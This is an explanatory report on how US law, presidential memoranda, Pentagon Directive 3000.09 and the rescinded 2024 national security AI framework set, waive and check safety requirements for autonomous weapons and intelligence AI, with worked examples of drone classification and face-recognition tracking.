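# Safety requirements in military and intelligence AI deployment

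## What a safety requirement is and who sets it

Armed forces and intelligence agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) to find targets, guide weapons, sort intercepted messages and draft staff papers. A safety requirement is a condition that such a system, or the people who use it, must meet before or during use. It may be a legal review, a test, a rule that a person must approve each strike, a ban on some use, or a clause in the contract with the company that built the model. Most of these conditions come from inside the organisation that must obey them, so it matters who wrote a given rule and who can set it aside.

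The United States has the best-documented rules, and it rewrote several of them in 2026. In January, the Department of War (2026) issued a strategy that put speed of AI adoption first. On 5 June, President Donald Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers AI in military and intelligence work and replaced the previous administration's NSM-25. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026), an early reading, described the change as a shift in priority from governance to speed.

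### What they deploy

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. The Pentagon uses this definition in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which it last revised in 2023. Gregory Allen's 2022 commentary for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, gives the Israeli-made Harpy drone as an example. The Harpy circles an area for up to nine hours, waits for a radar signal that matches its onboard library, and attacks the source. It is decades old and needs no machine learning. It could fail if it encountered a decoy or a harmless transmitter whose signal looks like an enemy radar's.

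A semi-autonomous weapon, such as a homing missile, engages only the targets that an operator has chosen. Under the directive, a particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a chosen target, but a model of tank does not. A drone sent against one column of tanks is therefore semi-autonomous, but it would be autonomous if it were sent to destroy any tank of a given model in a valley. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, finds that participants in the policy debate still cannot agree on what the term covers.

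Decision-support systems recommend or rank targets, courses of action or intelligence findings, and leave the decision to a person. Suppose the software ranks a building as an enemy headquarters because of a record that is years out of date, and an officer with only a minute to decide approves the strike. No weapon malfunctioned, and a human was in charge throughout. In September, witnesses told Congress that a person's approval may not be enough to secure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Directive 3000.09 applies only to weapon systems, so much of this software falls outside it. The House Armed Services Committee wants the Pentagon to extend the directive to mission planning. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called this a "big change" in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on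 How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

Language models, the technology behind chatbots, now also run on classified networks. The Pentagon plans to give its three million civilian and military staff access to leading commercial models, at every level of classification, through a programme called GenAI.mil. These models typically fail by inventing facts. A model asked to summarise forty reports about a port may add a ship's arrival that appears in none of them, in the same confident prose as the rest.

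Intelligence analysis tools search imagery, translate speech, match faces and flag unusual patterns. They tend to fail when conditions no longer resemble their training data. A classifier trained on pictures of desert may mistake snow-covered farm machinery for missile launchers. Allen makes the general point in the CSIS commentary that a model's performance can drop if conditions change and nobody retrains it.

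In practice, these systems feed one another. For example, an analysis tool detects a vehicle, a decision-support system moves it up a priority list, a language model writes the briefing, and an operator fires a semi-autonomous missile. An early mistake can carry through to the strike, yet the most detailed American rules apply to the weapon at the end. The January 2026 AI strategy includes a project to build AI agents (software that carries out multi-step tasks) for everything from campaign planning to the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it.

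### The American bodies involved

- The Pentagon runs the armed forces and has used the name Department of War since September 2025.
- The Director of National Intelligence oversees the country's intelligence agencies.
- The National Security Agency intercepts foreign communications and helps protect national security systems, the government systems used for intelligence, military command, weapons and similar work.
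- Congress passes laws, votes money and writes a defence authorisation act each year.
- The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress and can recommend changes but not order them.

### Five sources of rules

The table ranks the sources of requirements from the hardest to remove to the easiest.

| Source | Who can change it | Who can waive it | Who checks compliance |
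|---|---|---|---|
| Statute and the law of armed conflict | Congress, for statute; states together, for treaties and custom | For statute, only officials whom Congress has empowered; for the law of armed conflict, nobody | Congress, GAO and sometimes courts; military lawyers |
| Presidential memorandum | The president alone | Officials whom the president names in it | Agency heads and White House staff |
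| Departmental directive | The department's leadership | For the main review in Directive 3000.09, the Deputy Secretary | The department's testers and lawyers |
| Guidance memo or principles | The official who signed it, or a successor | The same official, usually without a set procedure | The department itself, with occasional GAO audits |
| Supplier contract | Both parties | The party that the term protects | Contracting officers, and the supplier where it can see the use |

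Statute comes first because only a new act of Congress can repeal it, but Congress has so far put little of the substance of safety requirements into law. The Institute for Law & AI counted nearly two dozen AI provisions in the defence act for fiscal year 2026, many of which aim to speed up adoption. Others created a steering committee on advanced AI and called for a common method of assessing models. According to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*, section 1061 requires the Pentagon to report waivers of Directive 3000.09 to the congressional defence committees, with the weapon, the reason and the expected duration. The section does not give Congress the power to block a waiver.

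Congress may pass a firmer statute. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, describes a Senate committee draft from June that would write the directive's review process into law, set up a repository of failures and near misses, and forbid the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The House committee's version defers more to the Pentagon, and Liang considered the Senate text's final passage uncertain.

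The law of armed conflict is a body of treaties and custom. Among other things, it requires attackers to distinguish fighters from civilians and forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military gain. A government can leave a treaty, but customary rules still bind it, and no president or general can grant an exemption. Checking is the weak point, because the Pentagon's own components arrange the legal review of each autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon under Directive 3000.09, and no international inspectorate repeats that review.

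Presidential memoranda bind every agency they address and last as long as a president wants them to. Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026) reports that the Biden administration issued NSM-25 in October 2024. Trump rescinded it about twenty months later with a single sentence in NSPM-11. The waiver procedure in NSPM-11 concerns suppliers. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, but an agency head may grant an exception of up to one year and must report it in writing to two White House advisers within 30 days. The memorandum gives Congress no part in that procedure. It also includes the usual clause that it creates no right enforceable in court, so a person harmed by a breach could not sue under it.

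One step down, a departmental directive goes through a formal process inside the Pentagon, and any change to it is visible. Kathleen Hicks, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, approved the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09. In NSPM-11, Trump ordered an update within 90 days, a deadline that NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* put at early September 2026. A week after the order, US Senator Gallego wrote to the Secretary to ask how the Pentagon would offset the risks of any revision that shortened testing or limited human judgement (Gallego, 2026). Such letters record a concern but do not stop a revision.

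The 2023 text requires top officials to approve certain autonomous weapons, but the Deputy Secretary may waive this senior review in cases of urgent military need. The waiver clause does not cover the separate sections on testing and legal review, so on a plain reading a weapon that skips the senior review still has to go through both.

Guidance memos and statements of principle are looser. The best-known example is the set of five ethical principles for AI that the Secretary of Defense adopted in February 2020. According to JAIC's *AI Ethical Principles*, an account from what was then the Pentagon's AI office, they followed recommendations from the Defense Innovation Board, an advisory panel, and apply to combat and non-combat uses alike. The five are:

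- Responsible: staff exercise appropriate judgement and care, and remain answerable for the AI they develop and use.
- Equitable: the department takes deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias.
- Traceable: relevant staff understand the technology, and can audit its methods, data sources and documentation.
- Reliable: each system has explicit, well-defined uses, and the department tests its safety and effectiveness within those uses throughout its life.
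- Governable: the department designs systems so that it can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and can switch off a system that misbehaves.

Words like "appropriate" and "deliberate" set no threshold, so a principle that relies on them is hard to breach and officials seldom need a waiver from it. The Pentagon gave these five principles more weight for weapons by writing them into the 2023 directive, which requires the senior reviewers to verify that a weapon's AI will be consistent with them. The directive does not require this check for a language model that drafts staff papers.

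Outside audits of this layer take effect slowly. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2022) made seven recommendations about the Pentagon's AI strategies, inventory and division of labour. The Pentagon agreed with all seven, and GAO has closed six. The remaining one is to issue guidance on which part of the department is responsible for what. In August 2026, officials expected to finish that guidance by April 2027, five years after the audit came out.

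The ranking describes how hard a rule is to remove, but the higher document may not always prevail in practice. The January 2026 AI strategy is only a memo, but the Secretary used it to create a board that may waive any requirement not found in statute. On its face, that power covers directives, even though they rank above memos.

Contract terms come last in the table because they bind only one purchase, and because the government can usually end a contract or buy elsewhere. In the January strategy the Secretary also ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into AI service contracts within 180 days, so that a supplier's own usage policy could no longer narrow what the military does with a model. Where Congress has forbidden little, that language permits a great deal, and the executive branch can rewrite the remaining limits by itself. Unlike the three layers above them, contract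 terms can change only if someone outside the government agrees.

### Three meanings of safety

Officials, lawyers and companies use the word "safety" for three different aims.

One safety requirement is that the system works as intended. The White House's NSPM-11 defines reliability as performing as required, without failure, under given conditions, and robustness as maintaining a level of performance when conditions change. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 adds a qualification, which is that minimising failure means reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still meeting the mission. The directive expressly rules out reading this as a requirement for the least possible risk, which a weapon that never fired would meet.

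Another aim is to keep the use lawful and spare civilians. The two aims overlap in the directive's definition of an unintended engagement, which includes civilian damage beyond what the law of war and the commander's intent allow. But an accuracy test cannot show that someone chose the right target, since a missile can fly perfectly to the coordinates of a hospital.

The third is that the operator can always rely on the system and command it. The operator must be able to switch it off, as the "governable" principle requires, and nobody else should be able to. Under NSPM-11, agencies must ensure, by contract or other means, that no company or adversary can block, disable or degrade an AI system that personnel depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval.

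This last aim can conflict with a supplier's limits, as it did in early 2026 with Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. The Pentagon sought contract changes that would remove safeguards against using the models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. Anthropic refused, and in February and March the Pentagon took what Liang calls unprecedented coercive actions against it. A supplier's ban on autonomous weapons keeps a model out of work where its errors could kill, and a ban on mass surveillance protects civilians from misuse. To a commander, the same bans give a private firm a say in what a military system may do, possibly during an operation. Both positions are about safety, and no test result would settle the dispute, because the two sides disagree over who should decide.

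### Milestones, 2012 to 2026

- 21 November 2012: the Pentagon issues Directive 3000.09.
- 24 February 2020: the Pentagon announces its five ethical principles for AI.
- 25 January 2023: the revised Directive 3000.09 takes effect.
- October 2024: the Biden administration issues NSM-25.
- 9 January 2026: the Secretary of War issues the January 2026 AI strategy.
- February and March 2026: the Pentagon acts against Anthropic.
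- 5 June 2026: President Trump signs NSPM-11.
- 10 June 2026: the Senate Armed Services Committee finishes its draft rules on autonomous weapons and military AI.

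## How autonomous weapons are reviewed before fielding

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) requires realistic tests and a legal review before American troops may use an autonomous weapon. Some of these weapons also need the approval of three senior officials, once before development and again before fielding. Ashton Carter, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, issued the first version of the directive in 2012. The 2023 version is the latest public text. As of 5 December 2026, the Pentagon does not appear to have published the update that President Trump ordered in June.

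The directive covers guided munitions and armed platforms. It excludes cyber tools, unarmed vehicles, mines, and munitions that are unguided or that an operator steers by hand. It also applies only to the Pentagon. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) notes that the directive does not cover the Central Intelligence Agency, which has played an active role in the use of armed drones.

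### Who picks the target

The directive classifies weapons by what the operator decides. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that how advanced the software is does not affect the classification. A semi-autonomous weapon may find, track and rank targets, and even choose when to fire, provided that an operator has decided which individual targets or specific group to attack.

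Operator-supervised autonomous weapons are a subclass in which a person can stop an attack before the damage becomes unacceptable. They still count as autonomous because they do not need the person's approval to attack.

A weapon's classification can depend on how its crew uses it. A missile that locks on to its target after launch is semi-autonomous if the crew's tactics make it as likely as possible that only the chosen targets will be in view when the seeker switches on. The same missile would be hard to fit under that definition if the crew fired it into an area where any vehicle might be passing.

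Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the 2012 directive, annotated its successor for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. In *Noteworthy*, Scharre (2023) judged the new definition of a "specific target group" to be the later directive's most significant clarification. The definition distinguishes a particular formation of tanks from a model of tank.

### Human judgement without a human in the loop

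The U.S. directive on autonomous weapons requires that the people who command or operate an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force with it. It does not require a "human in the loop", someone who approves each attack. Many people believe it does, which Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote the directive, calls perhaps the most pernicious myth about it. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Horowitz (2025) explains that the drafters deliberately left the phrase "human in the loop" out of the text.

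Horowitz's examples show where people exercise judgement. The Navy has used the Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that protects ships from missiles and aircraft, since 1980. A sailor normally controls it directly, but can switch it to an automatic mode when more threats arrive than a person could track. The human judgement lies in the commander's authorisation and the sailor's decision to switch modes. Horowitz also imagines an air-to-air missile that uses image recognition to find an aircraft after launch, in a place where jamming has cut communications, so nobody can call it back. In his view, there is enough human judgement because a commander has authorised the use of force and an operator has fired the missile.

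The required judgement can therefore come well before the strike, and it can concern a place and a type of target rather than a particular vehicle. The Congressional Research Service describes it as human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon. A 2018 US government paper called "appropriate" a flexible term because no single level of judgement fits every weapon and setting. This flexibility also makes a breach difficult to prove.

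Under a firmer limit in the same text, a weapon must complete its attacks within a time and an area that match the commander's and operator's intentions. If it cannot, it must break off or get further input from an operator. The 2012 version limited only time. Scharre concludes that the Pentagon can no longer field an autonomous weapon with no limits on time or geography.

The myth persists partly because senior officials repeat it. The usual terminology also contributes, since the Congressional Research Service describes semi-autonomous weapons as "human in the loop", which readers can easily mistake for a rule about all weapons. Nuclear weapons are the exception, because the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review committed the United States to keeping a human in the loop for decisions on their use.

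### Tests and legal review

Testing applies to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons alike, whichever purchasing route a programme takes. Verification and validation establish whether the hardware and software meet their specification and suit the intended job. Developmental testing looks for faults while engineers can still change the design, and operational testing puts the weapon in the hands of its real users in realistic conditions. The U.S. Department of Defense text adds some demands that reflect the nature of software:

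- Testers must look for unanticipated behaviour that emerges in complex surroundings.
- They must test the weapon repeatedly against cyberattack.
- If it contains AI, they must confirm that the AI is robust and that engineers can quickly reprogram it on new data.
- After later changes, they must check that critical safety features still work.
- The armed service that owns the weapon must watch for changes in design or surroundings that call for more tests.

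The directive calls for "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will work as expected against an enemy who adapts. It leaves the department's research and engineering office to set minimum thresholds for risk and reliability.

Other directives require the legal review, so it would exist without this one. Each service must have lawyers check that any autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon it intends to buy or modify is consistent with domestic and international law, especially the law of war. In American practice, the lawyers ask whether the weapon would by its nature cause unnecessary suffering or strike indiscriminately, and whether a specific rule bans it. Horowitz stresses that every new weapon, autonomous or not, must meet this requirement.

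A favourable review clears the weapon for its intended use but does not clear each attack, for which the commander remains responsible. The intended use matters more with autonomous weapons, because software that can tell a tank from a lorry in open desert may fail to do so in a town.

### Senior review

The Under Secretary of Defense for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second most senior military officer, take part in both rounds of review. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering joins them before formal development, and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment joins them before fielding. Any of the three officials in a round can stop a weapon by withholding approval.

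Formal development begins fairly late, once a programme has matured its technology and completed a preliminary design. The directive does not limit earlier research, prototypes and experiments, so developers may have been testing a weapon for years before officials first review it.

At that point they judge a design and a set of plans. They must verify that:

- the design lets commanders and operators exercise appropriate judgement in the way they expect to use the weapon;
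- it keeps attacks within the intended time and area, or else stops or goes back to the operator;
- the design and the planned use together account for risks to people and things that are not targets;
- safety features, protection against tampering and cybersecurity minimise failures and their consequences;
- plans exist for realistic tests, with a standard that rises with the harm an error could do;
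- plans exist to keep any AI consistent with the Pentagon's ethical principles;
- lawyers have completed a preliminary review.

Before an autonomous weapon is fielded, officials check that the weapon, operator training and operating procedures have been shown to let people use it with appropriate judgement and within the law. Tests must have assessed its performance under realistic conditions, including enemy interference, and shown that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct bad behaviour. Trained operators must find the controls easy to understand and have clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The officials also check that someone is monitoring for changes that could cause failures, and that the full legal review is complete.

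A working group advises them but makes no decisions. Its members come from the policy, acquisition, research, legal, AI and testing offices and from the Joint Staff. All must be federal employees or serving military personnel, so no outsider sees the file.

Approval covers only the version of the weapon that officials reviewed. If a service substantially changes the weapon's algorithms, mission, operating environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures, so that it no longer matches what they approved, the weapon must go through both rounds of review again.

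### Exemptions and the waiver

Four kinds of weapon skip the senior review, although they still need tests and a legal review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to act autonomously;
- operator-supervised autonomous weapons that defend a staffed base, or a vehicle or ship with people aboard, against sudden or massed attack, and that engage only "materiel" targets, meaning equipment and not people;
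- operator-supervised autonomous weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels, again only against equipment;
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as some forms of jamming.

The 2023 revision widened this list. Scharre reads the 2012 text as requiring a defensive weapon to be located with people who could shut it down by hand if it malfunctioned. The revision allows the weapon to be elsewhere on a network. It also added an exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles, which Scharre notes lacks the condition about sudden or massed attack.

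If no exemption applies, any of the four officials who share the reviews may ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense for a waiver on grounds of urgent military need. The 2012 text listed these officials with an "and", which suggested that all of them had to agree. Scharre calls the waiver clause an escape from the entire approval process. The directive does not define urgent need or set a time limit on a waiver.

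The Department of Defense's earlier version also barred waivers of the legal review requirement. The 2023 clause has no such exception. This probably makes little practical difference, because a waiver does not affect each service's separate duty to arrange that review. However, a waiver could remove the senior officials' check that the lawyers had finished.

### One drone, several outcomes

Suppose the Army wants a drone that circles for up to forty minutes over a square ten kilometres wide and dives on any vehicle that its software recognises as a specific model of enemy tank. A soldier watches the video and can call off a dive.

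The drone is armed and guided, so the directive applies. The soldier has chosen an area and a model of tank, which is not a specific target group, so the drone is autonomous. It is also operator-supervised because the soldier can call off a dive, but supervision alone does not exempt it, and this drone is for attack. No earlier approval covers it. The Army may build and fly prototypes, but three officials must sign off before formal development. They would want to know, for example, what the drone does at the edge of its assigned area and how it responds to a tractor. After testing, the Army needs three signatures again.

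The table changes the design or its use and leaves everything else alone.

| Change | Senior review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The soldier must pick each tank, and the drone has no other mode | No | The drone is semi-autonomous |
| The soldier normally picks each tank, but the drone is meant to hunt alone if it loses its radio link | Yes | It has an autonomous mode |
| It only guards a staffed base against sudden attack by vehicles | No | Supervised defence against equipment is exempt |
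| It guards that base, but against soldiers on foot | Yes | The exemption does not cover human targets |
| It guards that base, but nobody can call off a dive | Yes | The exemption needs an operator who can intervene |
| It carries a jammer in place of its warhead | No | Non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment is exempt |
| The Army has approval for desert use and now wants to use the drone in towns | Yes, if the difference takes it outside the approval | New surroundings can require a fresh review |
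| A unit tries it in an exercise | Not yet | Exercises and experiments do not count as fielding |
| A war starts and commanders want it within weeks | Yes, unless the Deputy Secretary grants a waiver | Urgent need allows a waiver but does not guarantee one |

The same airframe can be exempt or not, depending on its intended use. Commanders may not later use an exempt weapon for another purpose without approval. But people inside the system trying to acquire the weapon make the first classification. The acquisition rules must require someone to document why a weapon is exempt, and the working group gives its opinion only if a service or agency asks for one.

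Jamming, which can cut a weapon's radio link, is common in modern war. The 2012 text barred a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform from starting to choose its own targets when communications failed. The 2023 text has no equivalent sentence and relies on the general rule that a weapon with an intended autonomous mode needs senior review.

### Whether any weapon has gone through

In 2019, when the policy was more than six years old, a Pentagon spokesperson said that "to date, no weapon has been required to undergo the Senior Review".

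There may have been nothing to review. Human Rights Watch quotes the Congressional Research Service as writing at the time that no weapon was known to have gone through the review because the United States was not known to be developing lethal autonomous weapons. The exemptions are consistent with this explanation, since long-serving systems such as the Phalanx are defensive and therefore exempt.

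Horowitz and Scharre, who worked on the policy, give less comfortable reasons. According to Horowitz, many people inside the Pentagon believed that autonomous weapons were prohibited, which would have discouraged them from proposing any. Scharre recalls that the old directive did not make clear how to start a review or even whom to ask, and that no step in the purchasing process required a programme to consider one. He saw the new paperwork requirement as a way to keep weapons from going unreviewed.

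All of these could be true at once. The empty record was harmless if no weapon qualified for review, but it offers little reassurance if programme staff never had to request one. However, there is no public evidence that a particular weapon went without a review it should have had.

Officials have disclosed very little since. At a briefing in January 2023, one official declined to tell civil society groups whether any weapon had gone through the 2012 process. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that a spokesperson gave a similar answer that September. In June 2026, DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) described the department as "largely unforthcoming".

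In July 2026, Tan knew of no report that the United States had deployed an offensive, fully autonomous weapon. The directive permits such a weapon once the senior officials approve it, so Tan's reading that the military does not currently authorise one is doubtful. Members of Congress may know more, because a 2024 law requires the Pentagon to report to the defence committees every year through 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed.

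### What critics and drafters dispute

Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, considers the 2023 directive an inadequate response to the risks. The group wants to ban weapons that select and engage targets without meaningful human control, and autonomous weapons that target people. The directive bans neither type, leaves "appropriate" undefined, and allows waivers, and the public cannot see how the Pentagon applies it.

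Some of the group's objections concern wording. The 2012 text said that tests would "ensure" a weapon worked as intended, but the new one refers only to "sufficient confidence", which Scharre agrees is softer. The drafters also removed several references to "control". A Pentagon official told the group that they did this for technical accuracy, because the word had raised questions about how control differs from judgement.

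The full text of the new definition of an "unintended engagement" includes unacceptable collateral damage, which weakens another of the group's complaints, that the definition would ignore harm to civilians who were not the target.

Horowitz accepts that the directive prohibits no type of autonomous weapon, but argues that a separate ban is unnecessary because a weapon that nobody could use lawfully would fail its legal review. He rejects "meaningful human control" because it implies more supervision than many existing guided missiles have. He describes the senior review as a simple checklist of requirements that any weapon should be able to meet.

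Outside specialists similarly told Breaking Defense (2023) that the revision had turned a vague process into a usable procedure without imposing major new limits on development.

The two sides mostly agree on what the document does but differ on whether existing law and testing are strict enough for weapons that choose their own targets. If Horowitz is right that the senior review is a checklist that adds no new standard, its value lies in having three officials outside the programme confirm that the service met the old ones. That check is lost if the review is waived or a generous classification exempts the weapon, and the public cannot tell how often either happens.

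### The revision ordered in June 2026

In NSPM-11, the White House set a deadline of 3 September 2026 for updating the directive. An opinion piece in the Washington Examiner's *Trump's AI mandate* noted the deadline that week. The memorandum also requires the directive to be reviewed every year, whereas Pentagon directives normally come up for renewal or cancellation every ten years. The new text must respect the chain of command and fit the memorandum's wider policy, which calls for both removing unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment and testing rigorously. Three months after the deadline, no new text is public, so readers cannot tell what, if anything, the Pentagon has changed.

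Congress could learn of a change to the directive before the public does, because a 2023 law requires the Secretary to notify the defence committees of any change within 30 days and explain it. In his June letter, Gallego asked how the new version would prevent autonomous weapons, semi-autonomous weapons and targeting software from causing friendly fire. He also warned that an enemy might trick a hastily fielded system into causing an incident, hoping that a host country would then restrict American bases or flights.

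Much of the argument since has been about definitions. Tan wants the existing ones clarified and gives the example of a brigade that sends a drone swarm against a particular formation of tanks that scouts saw twenty minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones now search for them one by one, it is unclear whether they are still attacking the group that a person selected. If they are, the swarm is semi-autonomous and exempt, but otherwise it has become an autonomous weapon that needed six signatures.

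CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for a larger change, treating the whole kill chain as a weapon system. This would include software that finds and ranks targets long before anything is fired, so many more systems might need review.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was partly about "fully autonomous weapons", a category that the directive does not define. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) equates full autonomy with the directive's autonomous weapons and contrasts it with weapons under human supervision. But the directive counts supervised weapons as autonomous too. A supplier and the Pentagon could therefore sign a contract using that term and still disagree about whether it covered a supervised weapon such as the Phalanx.

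The Senate committee's draft law instead spells out what human judgement requires. According to Liang, the requirements are supervision by an operator, a way to intervene or stop the weapon, a fail-safe that allows manual control, and records of how the system chose its targets. Read strictly, the requirement for a way to intervene could rule out Horowitz's example of a missile that nobody can call back, which the 2023 directive would allow with approval.

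The number of weapons that may need review is likely to grow. The Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to build and field uncrewed weapons quickly. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the command is due to begin initial operations by 1 October 2027.

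## Rules for intelligence agencies and other national security AI

Directive 3000.09 does not cover most of the AI used in intelligence work, such as software that sorts intercepts or matches faces. It binds the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, but not the CIA. From October 2024, a framework that accompanied NSM-25 covered much of this AI, banning specific uses and listing checks for others. President Trump rescinded the memorandum and the framework in June 2026 and told officials to write new rules. Six months later, no replacement appears to be public.

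### Why civilian rules do not apply

The White House budget office sets AI rules for civilian agencies in memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025). It requires agencies to apply minimum safeguards to AI that could have significant effects, and to stop using it if they cannot properly reduce the risks. The memorandum does not cover AI that forms part of a national security system. A summary by the law firm Hunton, *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies*, notes the same exemption in the companion memorandum on buying AI.

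The exemption depends on the system rather than the agency that owns it. Routine payroll, logistics and personnel software does not count as a national security system merely because it supports a military or intelligence mission. A Pentagon tool that sorts job applications may therefore come under the civilian memorandum, while the same model is exempt when used to rank intercepted messages.

There are practical reasons for separate rules. Civilian agencies must keep an inventory of their AI uses, and a public inventory from an intelligence agency would help foreign spies work out what the agency can detect. But separate rules need not be weaker. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* sets cybersecurity requirements for national security systems that equal or exceed the civilian ones. Under NSPM-11, AI rules for these systems need to match the civilian ones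 only "to the extent appropriate".

Vought added in a footnote that other policies govern national security systems. He cited the Pentagon's responsible AI strategy, the intelligence community's ethics principles and Directive 3000.09. He did not mention the NSM-25 framework, although it was in force and was the most detailed of these policies.

The European Union's AI Act also exempts AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by a public body or a company. This is partly because the EU's treaties leave national security to the member states. If police borrow an army's face-recognition system to look for burglars, the Act applies to that use, including its tight restrictions on live face recognition in public places. The Act does not apply to a security service that uses the same software only to catch foreign spies, although national law and human rights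 treaties still do.

### What the 2024 framework banned

Under the *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), agencies could not use AI with the intent or purpose to:

- profile, target or track people solely because they exercised rights such as free expression or assembly;
- unlawfully suppress free speech or the right to a lawyer;
- unlawfully disadvantage people because of characteristics such as ethnicity, sex, disability or religion;
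- detect or infer a person's emotions, except for a lawful and justified reason;
- infer a person's religion, ethnicity, sexual orientation, politics or similar traits from biometric data alone;
- estimate civilian casualties and damage before a strike without rigorous testing and oversight by trained staff;
- make the final decision on a person's immigration status or entry to the United States;
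- issue intelligence reports that rest only on AI output without warning the reader;
- remove the human "in the loop" from actions critical to a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons.

Some of these bans were narrower than they look. The ones on free speech and discrimination covered only conduct that was already unlawful. The framework allowed casualty estimates and AI-written reports with the stated safeguards, so those two items worked more like requirements than bans. It went furthest on biometrics and immigration, where it ruled out uses that the law might otherwise have allowed. Department heads could add to the list and had to publish any unclassified additions.

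### High-impact uses and the minimum practices

The framework classed a use that it did not ban as "high-impact" if the AI's output was a principal basis for a decision or action that could create or worsen significant risks to, for example, national security, civil liberties, privacy or safety. Agencies had to check every existing and planned use against that definition.

Agencies also had to presume that a use was high-impact if the AI controlled or significantly influenced certain activities. These included identifying or tracking people in real time using only biometrics for military or law enforcement action, and labelling someone a terrorist or an insider threat. The list also included malicious software that can rewrite or spread itself without human oversight, and finished intelligence analysis produced by AI alone. It did not include weapons, which Directive 3000.09 covered. Software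 that ranks targets for a commander was not listed either, though the general definition would probably have covered it.

Before using high-impact AI, an agency had to:

- write a risk and impact assessment covering the purpose, the expected benefit, the ways the system could fail and the quality of its data;
- test the system in a realistic setting;
- have someone outside the development team evaluate it, as far as practicable;
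- check for harmful bias, including large differences in accuracy between demographic groups where relevant;
- train and assess operators on that particular tool, and guard against automation bias;
- make named people accountable, with senior approval for the riskiest uses;
- give staff a protected way to report unsafe or prohibited uses;
- keep monitoring and testing the system, with periodic human reviews.

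Two of these practices barred an agency from using the AI if its benefits did not meaningfully outweigh the remaining risks, or if testing failed to show that it worked as intended. But the agency made both judgements itself, and its own chief AI officer could be the evaluator.

Agencies also had to tell the government's own staff when AI had informed an adverse decision about them, for instance in hiring or promotion, and, where practicable, let them appeal to a human. The framework offered no comparable protections to foreigners whom an algorithm had labelled as threats.

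Agencies had 180 days to comply, so the minimum practices became mandatory in late April 2025. They lasted a little over 13 months, which is too short to judge how well they worked.

### Waivers and the inventory

An agency's chief AI officer could waive a minimum practice for a specific system, after consulting officials such as the agency's privacy officer. The chief AI officer had to put the reasons in writing and could not delegate the decision. The officer could grant a waiver only if following the practice would increase risks to privacy, civil liberties or safety, create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations, or do exceptionally grave damage to national security.

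A waiver lasted up to a year, and the officer could renew it any number of times. The officer had to review every waiver annually and reassess it if conditions changed significantly. The head of the department and the president's national security adviser had to be notified of each waiver within three days. The framework provided no waiver for the banned uses.

Each agency also had to send the national security adviser a yearly list of its high-impact uses, including those under waiver. The Pentagon, the Director of National Intelligence and other department heads were to publish the number of waivers granted and the number still active, but did not have to identify the systems or give reasons. Civilian agencies, by contrast, must publish their waivers along with a justification, as Hunton notes.

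### Tracking a courier by face

Suppose an intelligence agency is looking for a weapons courier in a foreign port. It wants to run face recognition on live street cameras, and a military team will detain the courier when the software reports a match.

The system supports intelligence work, so the civilian memorandum does not apply. The 2024 framework would not have banned the plan, because the agency is pursuing a suspected smuggler. It would have banned tracking the same person solely for attending protests, or using software to guess the religion of passers-by from their faces.

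The plan is presumptively high-impact because it tracks a person in real time by biometrics alone for military action. If the agency combined the face match with the location of the courier's phone, it would no longer be relying on biometrics alone, so the presumption might not apply. Officials would then have to apply the general definition of high-impact. The plan should still qualify, because a false match could deprive an innocent person of their liberty.

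The assessment would then have to deal with errors. Suppose the cameras capture 200,000 faces a day and the software wrongly matches one face in 100,000. Even that low error rate would produce about 14 false alerts a week. If the courier passes a camera once a week, 14 of every 15 alerts would point to the wrong person. The framework called for testing in a realistic setting because tests on clear passport photographs would not reveal how much worse the software does at night or in rain. Operators would also need to know these figures, or they might treat each alert as an identification.

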